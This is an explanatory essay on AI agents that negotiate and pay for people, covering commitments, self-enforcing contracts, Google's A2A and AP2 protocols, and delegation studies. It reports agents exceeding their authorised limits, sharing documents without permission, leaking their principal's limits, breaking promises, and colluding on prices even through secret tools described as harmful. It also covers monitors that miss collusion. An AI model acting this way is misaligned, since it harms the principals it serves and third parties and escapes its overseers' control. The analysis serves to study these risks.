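Wu proposes a loyalty test for computer-access cases. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's right to enter a website. The presumption would fail if the agent's provider used the visit for its own ends, such as collecting data for another product. The test would be harder to apply to purchases, because the same purchase can get the buyer the laptop they wanted and earn the provider a commission.

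Echoing doesn't fit a duty of loyalty well either. The customer's agent in the Salesforce study spoke as if it represented the hotel when it welcomed Mr. Smith, but nobody had paid it to do so. A duty of reasonable care, which would cover testing for echoing before release, seems to fit that failure better.

A strict rule could also prohibit useful arrangements. A human agent normally needs informed consent from both sides to represent both in one deal, and this requirement would naturally extend to a provider whose agents represent the buyer and the seller. But in the group experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, one agent that served everyone did better than a separate agent for each person. Friends ordering dinner might reasonably want a shared agent, whereas the laptop buyer and seller would each want to know whether the other side's agent came from the same company.

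## Promises, enforceable contracts and signed mandates between agents

Courts can decide who pays after an agent makes a bad agreement. A principal can also limit beforehand what her agent can agree to, and two agents can make promises that a program will enforce. Whether either helps depends on when one side should believe what the other says it will do, which is an old question in game theory.

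### A threat that nobody has to believe

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff and the speaker isn't bound by it. A binding commitment removes the speaker's option to do anything other than what it committed to.

The used bicycle sale from the negotiation experiments illustrates the difference. The buyer will pay at most $100, and the seller will take no less than $70. Suppose the seller makes one final offer, either $75 or $95, and the buyer accepts it or walks away.

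| Seller asks | Buyer accepts | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | Buyer gains $25, seller gains $5 | Neither gains |
| $95 | Buyer gains $5, seller gains $25 | Neither gains |

Before the seller makes an offer, the buyer's agent writes, "We won't pay more than $80." If the seller asks for $95 anyway, the buyer gains $5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so she will accept. A seller who works this out will ignore the message and ask for $95.

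Now suppose the agent really can't pay more than $80, because the payment system would reject a higher payment, and the seller knows this. Asking for $95 would earn the seller nothing, while asking for $75 would earn $5. The seller therefore asks for $75, and the buyer gains $25 instead of $5 because she removed her own option to pay $95.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a human delegate with orders he can't change may get better terms than a principal who is free to give in.

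This works only if the seller sees the limit and believes nobody will raise it. If the agent can message the buyer and ask for another $15, the seller should hold out for $95. The seller can also set a limit for its own agent. If that agent can't go below $90, there is no sale and the $30 surplus is lost.

The buyer may also misjudge the seller. Suppose that, with probability *p*, the seller's true minimum is $85 and an $80 limit rules out any deal. With the limit she gains $25(1 − *p*) on average, and without it she gains $5 whatever the seller's minimum is, so the limit is worth setting only if *p* is below 0.8. If she would gain $15 without the limit, *p* would have to be below 0.4.

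### Whether agents keep their promises

Promises have the same weakness as threats. A seller who has already been paid gains nothing more by delivering, so a buyer who foresees this may refuse to pay first.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests promises in a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of a model, one playing red and one blue, cross a 4×4 board and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Each starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each remaining chip, and nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. In the main version, the players promise to supply chips for some of each other's later moves, as they can't swap chips directly. Either player can break its promise when the time comes.

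| Model | Promises not honoured | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 44% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 26% |

The first column includes players that had run out of the right chips, so it measures more than dishonesty. The reason for a broken promise makes no difference to a partner stuck on the board, but it changes the remedy, since a program could stop an agent from promising chips it won't have.

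Keeping promises was not enough for success either, because an agent also has to work out which promises it needs. Llama Scout broke more than half of its promises, yet both of its players finished far more often than GPT-4.1's.

### Contracts that a program enforces

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured list of squares and who would pay for each. Once both players had accepted the list, the program transferred the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay dropped to zero points. In a second version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and at every move the judge reread the whole negotiation to decide whether the contract covered that move.

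On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 79% of games with a structured contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract.

Ordinary-language and structured contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to arrange the rest through promises. With an ordinary-language contract, they agreed on only half as many of these arrangements (0.7 per game, compared with 1.4 with a structured contract). When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% with a structured contract. The players seem to have taken "we have a deal" to mean that they had everything they needed. A traveller's agent could make the same mistake by booking a room without asking about refunds.

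### Contracts between unequal players

On half of the boards, red could reach its goal alone but blue couldn't. Without contracts, no model found an arrangement on any of these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. Structured contracts raised blue's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change red's.

Red was missing a trade that would have left both players better off. Suppose red can cross in six moves using its own chips, finishing with 10 chips and 70 points while blue gets nothing. If each player pays for one of the other's squares, both finish with 70 points, so red gains nothing. If blue pays for two of red's squares and red pays for one of blue's, red finishes with 75 points and blue with 65. To get this second trade, red has to ask for unequal terms and find a route that crosses two blue squares. In 49% of the structured contracts on these boards, both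 players paid for the same number of squares.

Contracts that transferred points instead of chips went to the other extreme. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player owed the other any points. When red made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Enforcement holds agents to whatever they agreed, so a bad contract that a program will enforce is worse for a principal than a bad promise her agent could still back out of.

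Wyse and colleagues tested six fairly old models, each only against its own copy. They mostly ran each model once per board, so small differences may be due to chance. Every game was also a one-off, and agents that expected to deal with each other again might have had more reason to keep their word.

### Improving a deal that is already safe

Once two sides have a deal to fall back on, they can reveal more with less risk. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. For one group, the first agreement was final. In the other group, after the buyer and seller reached an agreement, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them separately and in confidence, then proposed a new deal that replaced the old one only if both accepted.

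Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. It kept the original price in 73 of the 75 and added other terms, such as a payment date, help with the transfer or assurances about ownership. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had included any terms besides the price. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the other group.

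A buyer with a product launch coming up hides her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to charge her more. After they fix the price, she can mention the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. In the bicycle sale, suppose the two have settled on $85 and that delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. Adding delivery for $7 leaves each of them $3 better off.

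Part of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, since the other group had no similar conversation. The scenario was also fictional, so nobody could check whether the added terms were worth anything in practice. A term can also reveal a secret, as when a clause requiring transfer by Friday reveals the deadline to the seller. This matters if the two will bargain again.

The negotiators were people. The method may protect agents' principals less well because it relies on each side to turn down bad proposals. In CT-Bench, the models accepted 86% of the contracts they negotiated, including many lopsided ones.

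### Agreements that agents should not make

Some promises between agents do more harm if they are kept than if they are broken. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market with three to eight agents, each selling the same product and trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers of identical goods would normally undercut each other until the price was close to cost, which here was a wholesale price of 10. When these agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices.

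The agents had no direct channel, but they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Honest competitors selling identical goods also end up at one price, so the relevant measure is how far above 10 the price stayed. Agents built on one model may also act alike without trying to. When a group of agents had to build a game, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their code branch.

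Acting alike can also hurt the agents. Anthropic had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone betrays. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

An agent told to maximise profit might agree to a minimum price with competitors' agents. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so the company it represents could face penalties for an agreement it never asked for. Enforceable contracts would make this problem worse, because cartels often collapse when members secretly undercut each other for gain, and a program that punished undercutting would remove that weakness.

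Telling agents that collusion is wrong may not prevent it. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a bluffing game and a game about shared resources. The agents used the tools when this gave them an advantage, even though the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others. A monitor that only reads messages could also miss price-matching, or raise a false alarm about agents that discuss a scheme but never carry it out. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, therefore uses a judge model to assess the messages and a separate score for how much the colluding agents gained.

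### Messages that nobody checks

Agents from different companies need a common format for their offers. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, lets an agent find another agent, read a description of its abilities and give it a task. A2A doesn't check the content of messages, so it will deliver a $680 offer for a laptop even if the buyer's agent has a $600 limit. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) notes that nothing in A2A makes a negotiation efficient, fair or resistant to manipulation.

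Albayaydh and Zhao added a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side receives it. They ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. With structured rules, every negotiation ended in a deal. In free conversation, one negotiation failed with one model and two failed with the other. Such a small difference is weak evidence for the rules.

An auction test showed that models don't always bid honestly even when the rules reward it. Each agent did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to it. One model did this in every trial, while the other came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials.

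### From instruction to payment

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, can run on top of A2A and does limit what an agent can buy. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out the steps for a buyer who won't be there when her agent pays. For the laptop buyer with a $600 limit, they would go like this:

1. She tells her shopping agent what she wants. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the acceptable items and shops and one for the payment.
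2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows her both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's own digital key, so another program can't use them.
3. She leaves, and the agent starts shopping. When it is ready to buy, the shop sends a signed checkout that lists the exact items and total.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this one checkout. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the text of the checkout, so nobody can change the price afterwards without breaking the match.
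5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card. If the payment is within her limits, the provider issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the items and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop then send signed receipts.

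A $680 total would fail at step 5, however persuasive the seller's agent had been.

According to *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor, while the shop gets the checkout mandate. This should stop the shop's agent from looking up the $600 ceiling and asking for exactly that. But hiding the ceiling also gives up the advantage Schelling described, because a limit can't influence a seller who doesn't know about it.

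### What a price ceiling lets through

In the worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user sets a ceiling of $200 and the agent pays $199. The payment is valid, and it would be just as valid if another shop were selling the same goods for $150. The laptop buyer's mandate would have similar gaps:

| What goes wrong | Whether the mandate stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent agrees to pay $680 | Yes |
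| It buys from a shop she doesn't trust | Yes, if she listed the shops she allows |
| It places repeat orders that add up to too much | Yes, if she set a total budget |
| The laptop can't be returned | Only if the mandate has a rule about returns |
| The agent pays $599 when another shop charges $500 | No |
| The agent tells the seller her limit | No |
| The agent writes $6,000 in the mandate instead of $600 | Only if she notices before signing |

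The last failure is possible because the shopping agent, a language model, drafts the mandates. Confusing cents with dollars could also cause errors. AP2's documentation defines the price range in cents and writes the $200 ceiling as 20000, but another example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read every figure as dollars would allow a payment of up to $20,000.

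Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2, but each one needs a data format and an exact procedure for checking it. "Returns accepted for 30 days" could work, but "a good price" would first need a definition, such as no more than 5% above the lowest of three quotes. The buyer could also lower her ceiling to $520, which would block the $599 purchase but might leave her without a laptop if prices had gone up.

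Even when a mandate blocks the payment, the agent may already have written "Agreed, $680", and whether that message creates a contract depends on the law of authority and mistake. The signed records should make the dispute easier to settle, since they show what the buyer approved and what the shop offered. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the process for resolving disputes to others. One candidate is the American Arbitration Association, which introduced its Legal Context Protocol in June 2026.

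### Asking the principal first

The buyer can also approve the final purchase herself. AP2 allows this from the start, and the shop or the credential provider can interrupt an automatic purchase and ask her to confirm it. She would then notice that a laptop can't be returned, provided the screen shows the return terms and she reads them. She wouldn't learn that $599 is a poor price unless the screen also showed her other offers.

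Asking the user to confirm everything would defeat the purpose of sending an agent. One compromise is to let the agent buy on its own for up to $550, require it to ask between $550 and $600, and forbid it to go higher. The agent should not tell the seller about the middle range, because a seller who knows the agent can ask for more money has a reason to hold out for a higher price.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether agents respect limits like these. In the test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, 17 models with public weights negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales for a simulated principal. In 2–23% of negotiations, depending on the model, the agent accepted an offer in the middle range without asking or shared a protected document without permission. Asking would have taken one turn.

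In some scenarios, the principal tightened the limit at turn three. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. These agents had stuck to their original instructions after the principal changed her mind, whereas a drifting agent might lose track of them. A signed mandate could cause the same problem if an old limit stayed valid, which is a good reason to follow AP2's advice and make mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

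### Evidence and secrets

The agents in Liu's scenarios also had to persuade the other side, which followed fixed rules. It improved its best offer if the agent shared relevant evidence, such as a receipt showing that a return was on time, and improved it again if the agent escalated the complaint. A simple hand-written program that shared evidence, asked for approval and kept secrets reached the right outcome without breaking a duty in 92% of scenarios and captured 70% of the available surplus. The best language model, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 75% of scenarios and captured 32% of the surplus.

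Programs that never shared evidence or escalated succeeded in only 13–15% of scenarios. They also made concessions differently, so the failure to share evidence can't explain the whole gap. When a company or institution falsely claimed that its offer was final, the language models escalated in only 56% of cases.

Agents were often worse at keeping secrets. Depending on the model, they revealed their principal's limit in 2–80% of negotiations. In one billing dispute, Gemma 4 26B asked for a $165 credit and added that its client would file a complaint if she didn't get at least $145. The company gave her exactly $145. A mandate that set a $145 minimum would have allowed this deal.

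To measure the effect of such a slip, Liu edited the first message of two models to include one sentence revealing the limit. When both versions reached a deal and the model hadn't revealed the limit on its own, its share of the surplus fell by about 0.3. This is close to a worst case, because the scripted opponent always exploited the revealed limit, and real models often don't. The tested models ran with little or no reasoning, and none were leading commercial models, so the best current agents may do better.

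Across all models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty. Liu then gave Qwen3.5 9B a code guard that blocked binding steps the principal hadn't authorised, much as a mandate would. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check messages, so the agent went on revealing secrets. The share of negotiations that reached the right outcome without a breach didn't change significantly. Protective instructions reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

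Stopping the leaks would take a filter on the agent's outgoing messages. For the laptop buyer, it could easily block any message containing "600", but a reply like "Take twenty off and she'll say yes" would be much harder to catch when the seller's price is $620.
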